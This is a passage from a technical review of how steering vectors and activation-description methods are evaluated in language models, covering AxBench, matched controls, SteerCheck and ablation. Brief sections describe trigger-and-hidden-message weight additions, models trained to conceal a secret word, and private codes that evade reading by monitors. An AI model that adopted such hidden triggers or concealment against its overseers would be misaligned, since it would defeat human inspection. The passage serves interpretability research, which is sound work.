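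The AxBench result leaves out code and maths, which were harder. The MAEM's accuracy was 69.5% on 128 code concepts and 42.1% on 38 maths concepts. Some of this difficulty came from the judge or the concepts themselves, since the judge could identify only half of the maths concepts even from real labelled texts. The MAEM also had trouble with concepts about form. For "structured lists", all 64 of its texts were lists, but their items were about politics, and the judge chose a concept based on the content.

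These results make it less likely that steering vectors usually lack the concepts they are named after. Shukla found almost no matches between AxBench vectors and the SAE features for their concepts, but here a judge could recognise most of the concepts from the vectors alone. The studies used different models, and the judge's task of choosing from ten candidates was far easier than ranking thousands of features. Still, the new result is consistent with SAE features being a poor reference for what the vectors represent.

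Recognising the concept does not show that the vector contains little else. The AxBench vectors themselves illustrate this. All the concepts in a genre, such as text or code, shared the same set of negative examples, and two vectors from one genre had a median cosine of 0.73. Suppose that each vector, scaled to length 1, is the sum of a shared part c and a part specific to its concept, all at right angles. Then

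v₁ · v₂ = |c|² = 0.73

so about 73% of a typical vector's squared length has nothing to do with its particular concept. The test does not penalise this, because the wrong candidates came from the same genre and the shared part could not help the judge choose between them.

Naming a concept without a list of candidates is much harder. In another test, the methods received the activation at the end of a short passage about an unstated concept, such as war for a passage that mentioned a telegram and a ration book. The MAEM's eight texts included the right word for 28% of passages, compared with 48% for the NLA's descriptions and 11% for the J-lens. The test used ordinary activations, not steering vectors, so we can't infer from these figures how often the methods could name a steering vector without a list.

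### Weak and random directions

A direction can be mostly noise and still pass the ten-way test. Suppose an honesty vector in this model, whose activations have 5,120 numbers, has a cosine of 0.2 with the reference direction, and the remainder is noise spread evenly over the other dimensions. If an honest passage contains an activation that has a cosine of 0.5 with the reference direction, its cosine with the vector will be about

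0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

Cosines with unrelated text would have a standard deviation of about 1/√5120, or 0.014. The highest cosine among 10 million unrelated tokens would be only about 0.07, or 5.2 standard deviations above zero. The honest passage would therefore come first in a corpus search, and a judge would probably identify honesty, even though 96% of the vector's squared length is noise.

The outcome would differ if the remainder were off-target content. If the same vector had a cosine of 0.9 with formality, an equally good example of formal text would score 0.45, and the search would return formal passages. These methods tend to find the largest component that matches some kind of text, so they could help tell noise from off-target content, provided the researcher looks at the scores as well as the texts.

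De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured MAEM scores for 512 random directions. The average was 0.05, barely above chance. An unrelated text of typical length would score up to about 0.03, because the score uses only the best of its roughly 47 tokens. The score is a useful warning because the MAEM writes something for every direction it receives, and a researcher who read only the text might find a meaning in it.

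It is less clear how low a score has to be before a steering vector looks like noise. The average of 0.76 for ordinary activations is too high a standard, because some real text produced each of those activations exactly, whereas a steering vector is a difference between averages. Scores for well-estimated steering vectors from the same model and layer would be a better comparison.

Some real directions also score poorly. In a separate test, 6.5% of SAE features did not activate on any of 64 MAEM texts. These failures were common among features for positions in lists and tables but rare among features for topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that a direction may not contain enough information about the context in which its feature is active.

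Oracles and NLAs don't provide a score of this kind with each answer. They also rescale the vector before reading it, so a tiny accidental difference looks as large as a real one. To test whether a describer invents meanings for noise, a researcher could split texts of the same kind into two random groups, subtract one group's average activation from the other's, and ask for a description of the result. A judge who doesn't know which vectors are real should then be able to choose "none of these". The ten-way test had no such option, so it could not measure how often a method suggests a concept that isn't there.

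### The describer's own knowledge

A description may come from what the describer already knows instead of what the activation contains. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that a common kind of test cannot distinguish these two sources. For example, a describer receives activations from a text about a country and has to name the country's currency. A fine-tuned describer based on Llama was right 64% of the time across six such tasks. The ordinary Llama model did just as well when it received the text and the question without the activations.

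They then invented people with made-up countries, foods and hobbies, and fine-tuned a target model on their biographies. Describers that had not been trained on the biographies got none of the facts right. In a later experiment with more invented people, they trained the describer on the facts but not the target model. A faithful describer would have had no facts to report, but this one gave the correct answer 27% of the time on average. It was no more accurate when both models had been trained on the facts, at 24%. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some answers were probably correct by chance.

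Bauer and colleagues discuss a related problem called *text inversion*. A describer may use the activations to reconstruct the text the model was processing, then answer from that text as any reader could.

Experiments on models with secrets provide evidence that describers sometimes report information that is in the activations but not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Their oracle named the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that did not mention it, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar test with NLAs and three secret words. The verbaliser's descriptions of the same text named different words depending on which model had processed it. Neither the text nor the verbaliser's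 own knowledge can explain that difference.

Text inversion is less of a concern for a mean-difference vector, because no single text produced it. But a describer can still add plausible details to a faint theme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs' claims about general themes were more accurate than their claims about specifics. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention. Results may also be worse on unfamiliar kinds of activation, and steering vectors are unlike the activations NLAs learn from. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained an NLA on web and chat text, where it recovered 63% of the variation between activations, compared with only 30% on mathematical reasoning. In one case it correctly described the model as having found a contradiction but quoted a sentence that the model had never written.

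*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Some of the description's claims may still be false. In artificial settings where the right answers were known, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that verbalisers and reconstructors developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French, which barely harmed reconstruction. However, paraphrasing and translation preserve false statements, so this test cannot rule out codes that depend on them. More reassuringly, they also found that deleting true claims usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the difference was too noisy to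 check individual claims.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that NLAs improved on every test early in training, but that longer training could make them worse on some tests.

Repeating the question can filter out some made-up answers. On the secret-word task, an oracle's answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues took ten answers for each case and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. A describer can also repeat the same mistake, so agreement between different methods would be stronger evidence. Such agreement may be uncommon. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an oracle and an NLA reading the same activations shared only a minority of concepts.

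If a description doesn't mention a concept, that is only weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and describes oracles that fail to report particular concepts.

### Checking examples with a forward pass

Example texts partly address the objection. Anyone can run a MAEM's text through the original model and measure the text's cosine with the direction, which takes one *forward pass*, or run of the model over the text. The original model determines the score, so it doesn't matter whether the MAEM used its own knowledge to write the text.

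The check applies to the whole text, not to each idea in it. In one case, De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave both methods an activation from the original model when it had to name the capital of the largest island nation. The MAEM's texts usually mentioned Indonesia, which was correct, while the NLA's suggested Australia or New Zealand. Yet both sets of texts reached similar cosines with the activation. In the MAEM's texts, the cosine was highest at the word "at", near the end of the question, and close to zero at "Indonesia". The forward pass therefore could not show which country was right. A researcher could test one idea by changing only that part of the text and remeasuring the cosine.

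High-scoring examples can also be too narrow. The objective rewards the single best match, and a MAEM's texts for one direction tend to resemble each other. A model's descriptions of SAE features based on these texts covered only 38% of new passages that activated the features, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus search. A MAEM could therefore produce eight convincing examples of just one concept for a steering vector that combines several.

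The check also measures what activates a direction, which may differ from what the direction causes, though the two sometimes agree. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small additions to a model's weights that each detected a trigger along one direction and wrote a hidden message along another. One addition responded to "Norway" with "rage, hate, destroy". Given only the writing direction, the MAEM produced a word from the message in 85% of its texts for 32 themed triggers, counting whichever sign of the direction worked better. For 16 triggers that were three-digit codes, the figure was 21%.

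The two clearly differ for the inverted wealth-seeking vector that Torop and colleagues found. A MAEM would probably produce texts about pursuing wealth for that vector, and those texts could pass the forward-pass check even though the vector steers the model away from pursuing wealth.

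## How steering vectors are judged

Researchers can guess a name for a direction from the texts that activate it, but they have to steer the model with it to find out what it does as a steering vector. Almost any vector changes the output if it is long enough, so a change alone is weak evidence that the name is right. Better tests measure how much steering degrades the model's performance and whether other vectors have the same effect. It is hardest to show that the effect concerns the named concept and that the model uses the direction when it isn't being steered.

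### Ratings of steered text

Many papers compare steering methods on *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features for two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 replies that contain it, and the unsteered Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary replies for contrast. Researchers build a vector from these replies, then steer Gemma with it on ten everyday instructions at 14 strengths.

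A judge model gives each steered reply a 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. More mentions of the concept therefore can't make up for gibberish. Half of the instructions are used to choose the best steering strength for each concept, and the other half are used to compute the reported score.

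| Method | Detection score (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| One direction trained for both detection and steering (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored highest, fine-tuning methods scored between 0.62 and 0.74, and most steering vectors scored far lower. The probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering vectors, which is unsurprising because detection and steering use a direction very differently.

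Some ordinary replies contain the concept, so a model scores above zero without any steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a baseline of about 0.16 for three models, using 50 of the concepts. If the baseline was similar for the original Gemma models, the SAE features barely raised the score and the probes lowered it.

The 2025 ranking is now mainly of historical interest. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) tests vectors trained on pairs of replies with and without the concept, and *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) presents a method that imitates a prompt's effect on the activations. Prompting is still the usual standard of comparison, and its score has stayed about the same. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports 1.079 for prompting on Gemma 2 9B, compared with about 1.07 originally. The newer results are hard to combine into one ranking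 because the papers use different models and often only 50 or 100 of the concepts.

Evaluations also differ in the quality they require of steered replies. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports results that count a concept only if its steered replies reach a minimum rating for fluency and instruction following. Raising the minimum from 1.4 to 1.5 increased one method's gain over the unsteered score from 96% to 119%, but only because the stricter rule excluded concepts that the method handled badly. At a minimum of 1.7, no concept qualified for every method.

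AxBench is also limited in the concepts and side effects it covers. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that concepts taken from SAE features are often very narrow, and that the instructions were not designed to test them. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), AxBench measures side effects only on instruction following and fluency.

Checking the relevance and coherence of steered replies matters a great deal. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including talking like a pirate, manipulation and impersonating Marie Curie. For personality traits, steered replies scored 90.8 out of 100 for the trait, compared with 87.9 for prompting. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Across all the behaviours, steered replies averaged 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence,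 while prompted replies averaged about 80 and about 88. As steering grew stronger, the trait at first became more visible, then faded as the text became less coherent.

The distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict which vectors would work. Across the 50 behaviours, its correlation with the trait score was −0.045.

### Changes in behaviours that nobody targeted

A vector can produce fluent, relevant text and still change something the judge doesn't rate. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) combined 17 datasets in *SteeringControl* to look for such changes. They steered two models to change three behaviours: harmful replies, social bias and hallucination. They then measured ten others, including sycophancy, political views, commonsense morality and expert-level reasoning.

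Their *effectiveness* score is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, averaged over the targeted behaviours:

effectiveness = average of (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, is half of the possible improvement. A second score, *entanglement*, summarises how much the other behaviours change. No method was best throughout, and results depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour. Some combinations caused severe entanglement.

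A steering method can have a low entanglement score even if its vector is not specific. Some methods steer only when a prompt resembles those used to build the vector, so they don't steer the model on unrelated tasks. The vector might still cause large side effects if it were always active.

Any fixed list of tested behaviours can also miss some effects of steering. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built mean-difference vectors for seven behaviours in four models and chose steering strengths meant to lower scores by no more than 3 percentage points on any of three standard benchmarks. Accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test outside those three, fell by 10 points on average. The drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases, partly because the test used just 64 questions.

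The test format also affects the results. Raj selected the vectors using multiple-choice questions with two options, where they worked reliably. In free-form replies, the sycophancy vectors still raised or lowered sycophancy as intended, but steering either towards or away from hallucination increased it slightly, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4.

### Comparing a vector with matched controls

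Even if a vector for corrigibility makes a model more corrigible with acceptable side effects, many other vectors might have done the same. To test this, researchers also steer with *matched controls*, which resemble the vector in some respect, such as length, but lack its supposed content.

Raj compared steering vectors with three kinds of control at 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength, using 20 controls in each comparison. The first kind was a random direction of the same length as the real vector. The second was a vector made from the same examples with the labels shuffled. The third was a random direction whose strength Raj adjusted until it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did.

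The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the averages for all three kinds of control were near zero. This is good evidence that the learned directions matter, at least on multiple-choice questions. For at least one kind of control, though, the real vector was above the controls' 97.5th percentile at only 72.5% of the settings.

Random directions are an easy standard to beat, because they rarely resemble anything the model represents. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) used harder comparisons for two function vectors. One made Qwen put verbs into the past tense, and the other made Llama translate English into Spanish. The paper's score measures how much a vector makes the model favour the right answer over an alternative. A score of 1 equals the gain from copying activations from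 a prompt with correct examples into the chosen layer and all later ones.

| Direction, at the same length | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| The task's function vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Three other directions built from prompts | 0.612 to 0.665 | 0.085 or lower |
| Random direction | 0.175 | 0.085 or lower |

In Llama, only the intended vector worked, but in Qwen all three comparison vectors did at least as well as the intended one. Two of them came from prompts for the same task, so their success is not surprising. The third was the function vector for a different task, and its success is much harder to reconcile with the name "past tense". Comparing the intended vector only with random directions would not have revealed this.

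These are only two settings, and Shih and colleagues chose them because steering worked well in them. The results show that specificity can vary between models, but they don't show how often it fails.

### SteerCheck and controls that resemble the target

Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore compare directions at equal disruption of the model's predictions on neutral prompts, as Sadeghi and Becker did. For a small push of strength c along a direction v,

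disruption ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where the matrix F records how strongly the predictions respond to each direction.

An inert component adds nothing to this disruption. Suppose an honesty vector has a cosine of 0.2 with the reference direction and the rest of the vector is inert. The researcher could apply it at five times the strength of the reference direction without exceeding the disruption limit, and it would steer equally well. If the rest of the vector disrupted the model a lot, the researcher would have to apply it at a lower strength, and it would steer poorly. Comparing vectors at equal disruption therefore penalises the remainder according to how much it disrupts the model, regardless of its size.

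Luo and colleagues applied the method to a mean-difference vector intended to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. The vector shifted the model's preference for the correct answer by 4.23 on a logarithmic scale. They compared the vector with 320 controls of each kind.

| Controls | Standard deviation of their cosine with the vector | Effect at the controls' 95th percentile | Controls that beat the vector |
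|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions of variation | 0.338 | 3.84 | 0 |
| Same examples with shuffled labels | 0.577 | 4.12 | 4 |

The vector clearly beat the first two groups, but its result against the shuffled-label controls missed the significance level the researchers had set in advance. The four shuffled-label controls that beat the vector had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with it.

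A shuffled control can keep much of the steering vector's direction. To build one, a researcher takes the activation difference for each pair of examples, reverses its sign with probability one half, and averages the results. If every pair had the same difference d, the average would be a multiple of d, and rescaling it would give either the steering vector or its opposite.

Real differences are less uniform. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i and u the steering vector at length 1. The standard deviation of a shuffled control's cosine with u is then about

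A = √(average of (dᵢ·u)²) / √(average of |dᵢ|²)

Adding more pairs does not reduce A, because the shuffled average's component along u and its total length shrink at the same rate. For this vector, A was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. Across 21 sets of activations from two Qwen models, the cosines had standard deviations between 0.44 and 0.92.

Braun and colleagues linked reliable steering to directional agreement, which is closely related to A. The most reliable vectors therefore also tend to be the ones most similar to their shuffled controls.

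Raj's shuffled controls had an average effect of zero, but given this geometry, many of them could still have steered strongly. About half would have pointed partly towards the real vector and half partly away from it, so their effects would cancel on average. The spread of the controls' effects, along with their cosines, is more informative than their average.

Luo and colleagues also used the 960 controls to measure how the effect depends on the cosine with the steering vector.

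| Average cosine with the vector | Share of the vector's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

On this evidence, a direction with a cosine of 0.2 to the vector would have roughly 60% of the full effect. If the effect were proportional to cosine, as it roughly was in Gangloff's experiments, we would expect only 20%. But directions at right angles to the vector already had 29% of the effect, which makes the 60% less impressive.

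Most of the partly aligned controls came from the vector's own training examples or from the main directions of variation, so their unaligned parts were not arbitrary. A partly aligned vector with a different kind of unaligned part might do worse. Luo and colleagues made these measurements after seeing the main results, and they cover one behaviour at one layer of one model. Still, they show that outperforming random directions is weak evidence for a particular vector, since many directions with a cosine of 0.3 to that vector would also outperform most random ones.

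The full SteerCheck test also requires good results on the questions where steering works worst. The sycophancy vector failed this requirement against all three groups. A vector that made models continue English text in French passed the whole test in both Qwen and DeepSeek. The analysis assumes that the labels could equally well have been reversed, and none of the passes remained when it allowed for a modest violation of that assumption.

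### Correcting the user or just disagreeing

A steering vector can outperform every control and still be labeled with the wrong concept, because controls don't rule out a real and specific effect on a different concept. The month-shift vectors, for example, passed several standard checks but made the model perform a different task from the one they were named for.

Luo and colleagues tested their sycophancy vectors on 64 facts, with two prompts for each, one in which the user was wrong about the fact and one in which the user was right. A vector for factual accuracy should improve the score on the first prompt without lowering it on the second. Across two models with two measures each, steering always improved the score when the user was wrong, but in three of the four cases it also lowered the score when the user was right. "Disagreeing with the user" would therefore describe the effect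 of these vectors better than "factual accuracy".

The results were different for free-form replies. Human raters found that steering DeepSeek raised the share of replies with the correct fact by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and did not lower it when the user was right. In Qwen the gain was only 1.6 points, too small to count as an improvement. The researchers had also planned to use a judge model, but its ratings agreed too poorly with the human ratings to meet their standard. Many steering studies rely on such judges without checking their ratings against human ones.

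### When the effect is only a preference for a label

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes a vector that seems to repair a model's reasoning. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. It answered "entailment" almost every time and missed all 4,957 contradictions in the test. It correctly accepted that "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies that Bob is a friend of Alice, but it also accepted that "Alice is married to Bob" implies that Alice is married to Alice.

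One steering vector was the average activation on questions the model got right minus the average on questions it got wrong. Adding it in a late layer, only on the questions with contradictions, raised accuracy on them to 100%. When the vector was added on entailment questions, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called 298 of the 500 examples contradictions.

They call this test *Cross-Rule Transfer*. Its logic is that a real improvement in reasoning should not damage related tasks that the model can already do. Two further results suggest that the vector mainly changed the final label:

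- Adding a constant to the score of the word "contradiction" gave the same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning benchmarks.
- The vector worked fully when they added it only at the final label, and not at all when they added it only during the model's written reasoning.

The evidence against this particular vector is strong, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper suggests. The model gave the same answer to nearly every question, so the questions it got right were almost all entailments and those it got wrong were almost all contradictions. No vector built from these two groups could distinguish good reasoning from the type of question. The paper recommends the obvious remedy, which is to balance the labels within each group.

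Cross-Rule Transfer is also too strict a test for most steering vectors. Adding a vector that really represented contradiction would still make the model treat consistent statements as contradictory, just as adding an evil vector makes harmless replies evil. Failing the test therefore shows that a vector doesn't repair reasoning, but the vector may still represent a concept.

The paper is also inconsistent about steering strength. Its text says that no strength restores contradictions without harming entailments, but its table shows perfect accuracy on the full test at strengths from 0.25 to 1, with a sharp fall only at 1.5, the strength used for the audit. If the table is right, a lower strength would have avoided the damage. The vector's sign is also puzzling. By the paper's formula, adding the vector should move activations towards those for entailment questions, but it made the model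 answer "contradiction".

Changing what a label means is a more direct way to separate the label from the concept. Shih and colleagues did this with function vectors, giving the answers new labels while keeping the task the same. Without steering, the models followed the new labels, but the effect of the vectors did not reverse as it should have, and part of it stayed tied to the original word.

### The Answer-Basin hypothesis

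In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that researchers who probe or steer for concepts such as correctness and safety often measure or change something else. They define an *answer basin* as all the replies a model could write that amount to the same answer, and the basin's mass as the total probability of those replies. They hypothesize that a direction named "correct" tracks the mass of each answer's basin.

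Models tend to give correct answers a high probability. To separate correctness from probability, Yu and colleagues trained probes on two sets of questions. In one set, the correct answer was much more probable than a wrong one, and in the other it was much less probable. The labels were accurate in both sets. On new questions, probes trained on the first set chose answers better than a simple probability baseline, and probes trained on the second did worse than the baseline. This happened in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets.

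They also trained probes only on wrong answers, to predict which of two the model found more probable. On a set of science questions, such a probe for Qwen2.5-7B still chose the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 79% for a probe trained on all kinds of answers and 50% for the baseline.

The hypothesis also predicts when steering will backfire. Adding a "correct" vector should give the largest relative boost to whichever answer the model already gives the higher probability. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3. Steering might change these to 0.8 and 0.2. If the model started with 0.3 for the right answer, the same vector might reduce it to 0.2. Yu and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma 3 4B on questions about social bias and safety, using a single vector they built by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones.

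Perhaps the best reply is that a model can represent only its own judgement of what is correct, and that the direction represents this concept rather than the truth. When the model prefers a wrong answer, it may well judge that answer to be correct, and the direction would then favour it. This reply also fits the probes trained on wrong answers, since a more probable wrong answer may also be closer to correct.

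To separate the two accounts, researchers would need questions that the model can answer correctly but is likely to answer falsely, for example because the prompt tells it to imitate a person with a common misconception. On these questions, a direction should favour the true answer if it represents the model's judgement, and the misconception if it represents answer probability.

The hypothesis is also narrower than the paper's subtitle, *We Are Not Probing or Steering Concepts*, implies. All the experiments involve answering questions, mostly with a fixed set of options, and the steering reversal comes from one model and two datasets. It is unclear what an answer basin would be for a vector that makes a model write in French or more formally. For honesty and correctness vectors, though, the result is a good reason to test questions the model gets wrong separately from those it gets right.

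### Removing the direction

Steering shows that adding a direction is enough to change a behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on that direction. Ablation tests for that reliance more directly, because removing a direction the model uses should weaken the behaviour.

In 2026, one researcher compared detection, steering and ablation for refusal and sycophancy directions in several families of models. Almost all the directions detected the behaviour well, and all could steer it. Ablation gave much less consistent results. In Llama 3, ablating the mean-difference direction for sycophancy reduced sycophancy, but ablating the logistic-regression direction had no clear effect. In Gemma 2, ablating the mean-difference direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while ablating the logistic-regression direction lowered it, as intended.

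The researcher's explanation is that when a confound makes up most of a mean difference, ablation mainly removes the confound and leaves the part that controls the behaviour in place. This suggested a *necessity check*:

1. Build the mean-difference vector.
2. Find the direction along which texts within each group vary most, remove it from the activations and build the vector again.
3. If the two vectors have a cosine of at least 0.80, keep the original. Otherwise use the adjusted one.
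4. Ablate the chosen direction at every token. Accept it only if the behaviour changes in the expected direction and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

For refusal in Gemma 2, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.54. Ablating the adjusted vector cut refusals by 17 points. Across 22 cases, the procedure found a working direction in 17 and gave a warning in the other five.

The threshold of 0.80 is provisional. The researcher chose it after seeing that the cosines fell into two groups, with none between 0.55 and 0.92, and any threshold in that range would have given the same results. Nobody has shown that other behaviours will produce the same gap.

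Ablating a direction can mislead researchers whether or not the behaviour changes. A behaviour can survive the loss of a direction that the model uses, because later layers may rebuild what was removed. A behaviour may also weaken because ablation removed something else that it needs. Ablating other directions of similar importance to the model would help to rule this out.

Ablation is nevertheless one of the harder tests for a weakly aligned vector to pass. A researcher can make up for a low cosine by steering harder, but ablation takes no account of a vector's length. Suppose that the model uses only the reference direction w, and that an activation lies one unit along it. Ablating v = 0.2w + r leaves

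w − 0.2(0.2w + r) = 0.96w − 0.2r

so 96% of the honesty component remains. If ablating such a vector nevertheless made the model much less honest, the remainder must contain something that matters for honesty, or the reference direction must be wrong.

### Controlling a behaviour and representing a concept

A vector that passes all these tests may still not be the model's own representation of the concept. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that causality is the key to interpretability claims that generalise. They distinguish three kinds of claim, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before:

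- *Association:* activations along a direction go together with refusal.
- *Intervention:* changing the activations along that direction changes how often the model refuses.
- *Counterfactual:* in this particular reply, the model would have refused if the activation had been different.

Steering experiments support claims about interventions. In the paper's terms, they identify a "control handle", which need not be a variable that the model uses to compute its answer. For instance, a vector may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut. To claim that the model represents honesty along a vector, researchers would also need evidence that the vector works on new kinds of text, that its effects stay specific, and that it combines with the model's other computations as honesty should. Even the necessity check measures only an average change over many prompts, so it can't show that the model used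 the direction in any particular reply.

Researchers often don't make these differences clear. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence justified. They say this may reflect loose terminology in a young field rather than unreliable findings.

Some researchers reply that usefulness is enough. If a vector reliably makes a model more honest, it may not matter whether the model uses the same direction when it isn't being steered. That is reasonable as long as conditions stay the same, but Joshi and colleagues worry that a vector that relies on a shortcut may stop working without warning when conditions change.

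Shih and colleagues give a rare example of the stronger kind of evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a bit, a value of 0 or 1, that depended on the order of the moves. They edited the model's activations to flip the bit but left the written text alone. If the model uses the bit, it should apply the next move to the flipped value. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for control edits. When they changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly.

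A function vector built for the first version of the task produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, so its effect on the output was similar to, but slightly weaker than, that of the edit that changed the bit. But its median cosine with that edit was only 0.25, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the part of activation space that stores the bit. The vector controlled the answer without directly writing the state that the model normally uses, though later layers may have converted the vector into that state.

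The function vectors for past tense and Spanish were even further from normal activity, at 77 and 26 times the length of the change in activation that correct examples cause at the same layer. When scaled down to the length of that change, they had almost no effect. Names such as "translate into Spanish" therefore describe what these vectors do when a researcher adds them at many times the normal size. The model may represent the task in some other way or at other layers.

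### What each test can show

This table omits Shukla's search for matching SAE features because that search tests whether a vector matches a label, not what the vector does. "Weakly aligned" here means having a low cosine similarity with the reference direction.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open | How a weakly aligned vector could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's ratings of steered text | The replies fit the description and are still fluent and relevant | Whether other vectors would do the same, and side effects that the judge doesn't rate | A longer push makes up for the low cosine, and the remainder does little harm |
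| Behaviours that nobody targeted | The listed behaviours hardly change | Every behaviour that is not on the list | The remainder is inert or affects something untested |
| Random controls matched on length or disruption | The effect is larger than that of an arbitrary direction | Whether vectors for other concepts would work as well | A small aligned component is enough to beat directions that have none |
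| Shuffled labels | The effect depends on which texts had which label | Confounds that differ between the two groups of texts | The remainder is a confound that produces the effect |
| Reversed situations, new labels and tasks the model can already do | The effect is not just a fixed answer or a habit of disagreeing | Other shortcuts that the new cases share with the old ones | The remainder does not favour any label or user |
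| Questions on which the model prefers the wrong answer | The vector does more than strengthen existing preferences | Whether the effect extends beyond answering questions | The aligned component is strong enough to overcome the preference |
| Ablation | The behaviour depends on something along the direction | What that something is, and whether the model used it in a given reply | The remainder contains something else that the behaviour needs |
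| Editing a state with known consequences | Later steps use the edited value as the concept predicts | Concepts that have no exact rule to test | The reference direction is wrong, or later layers convert the vector into the right state |
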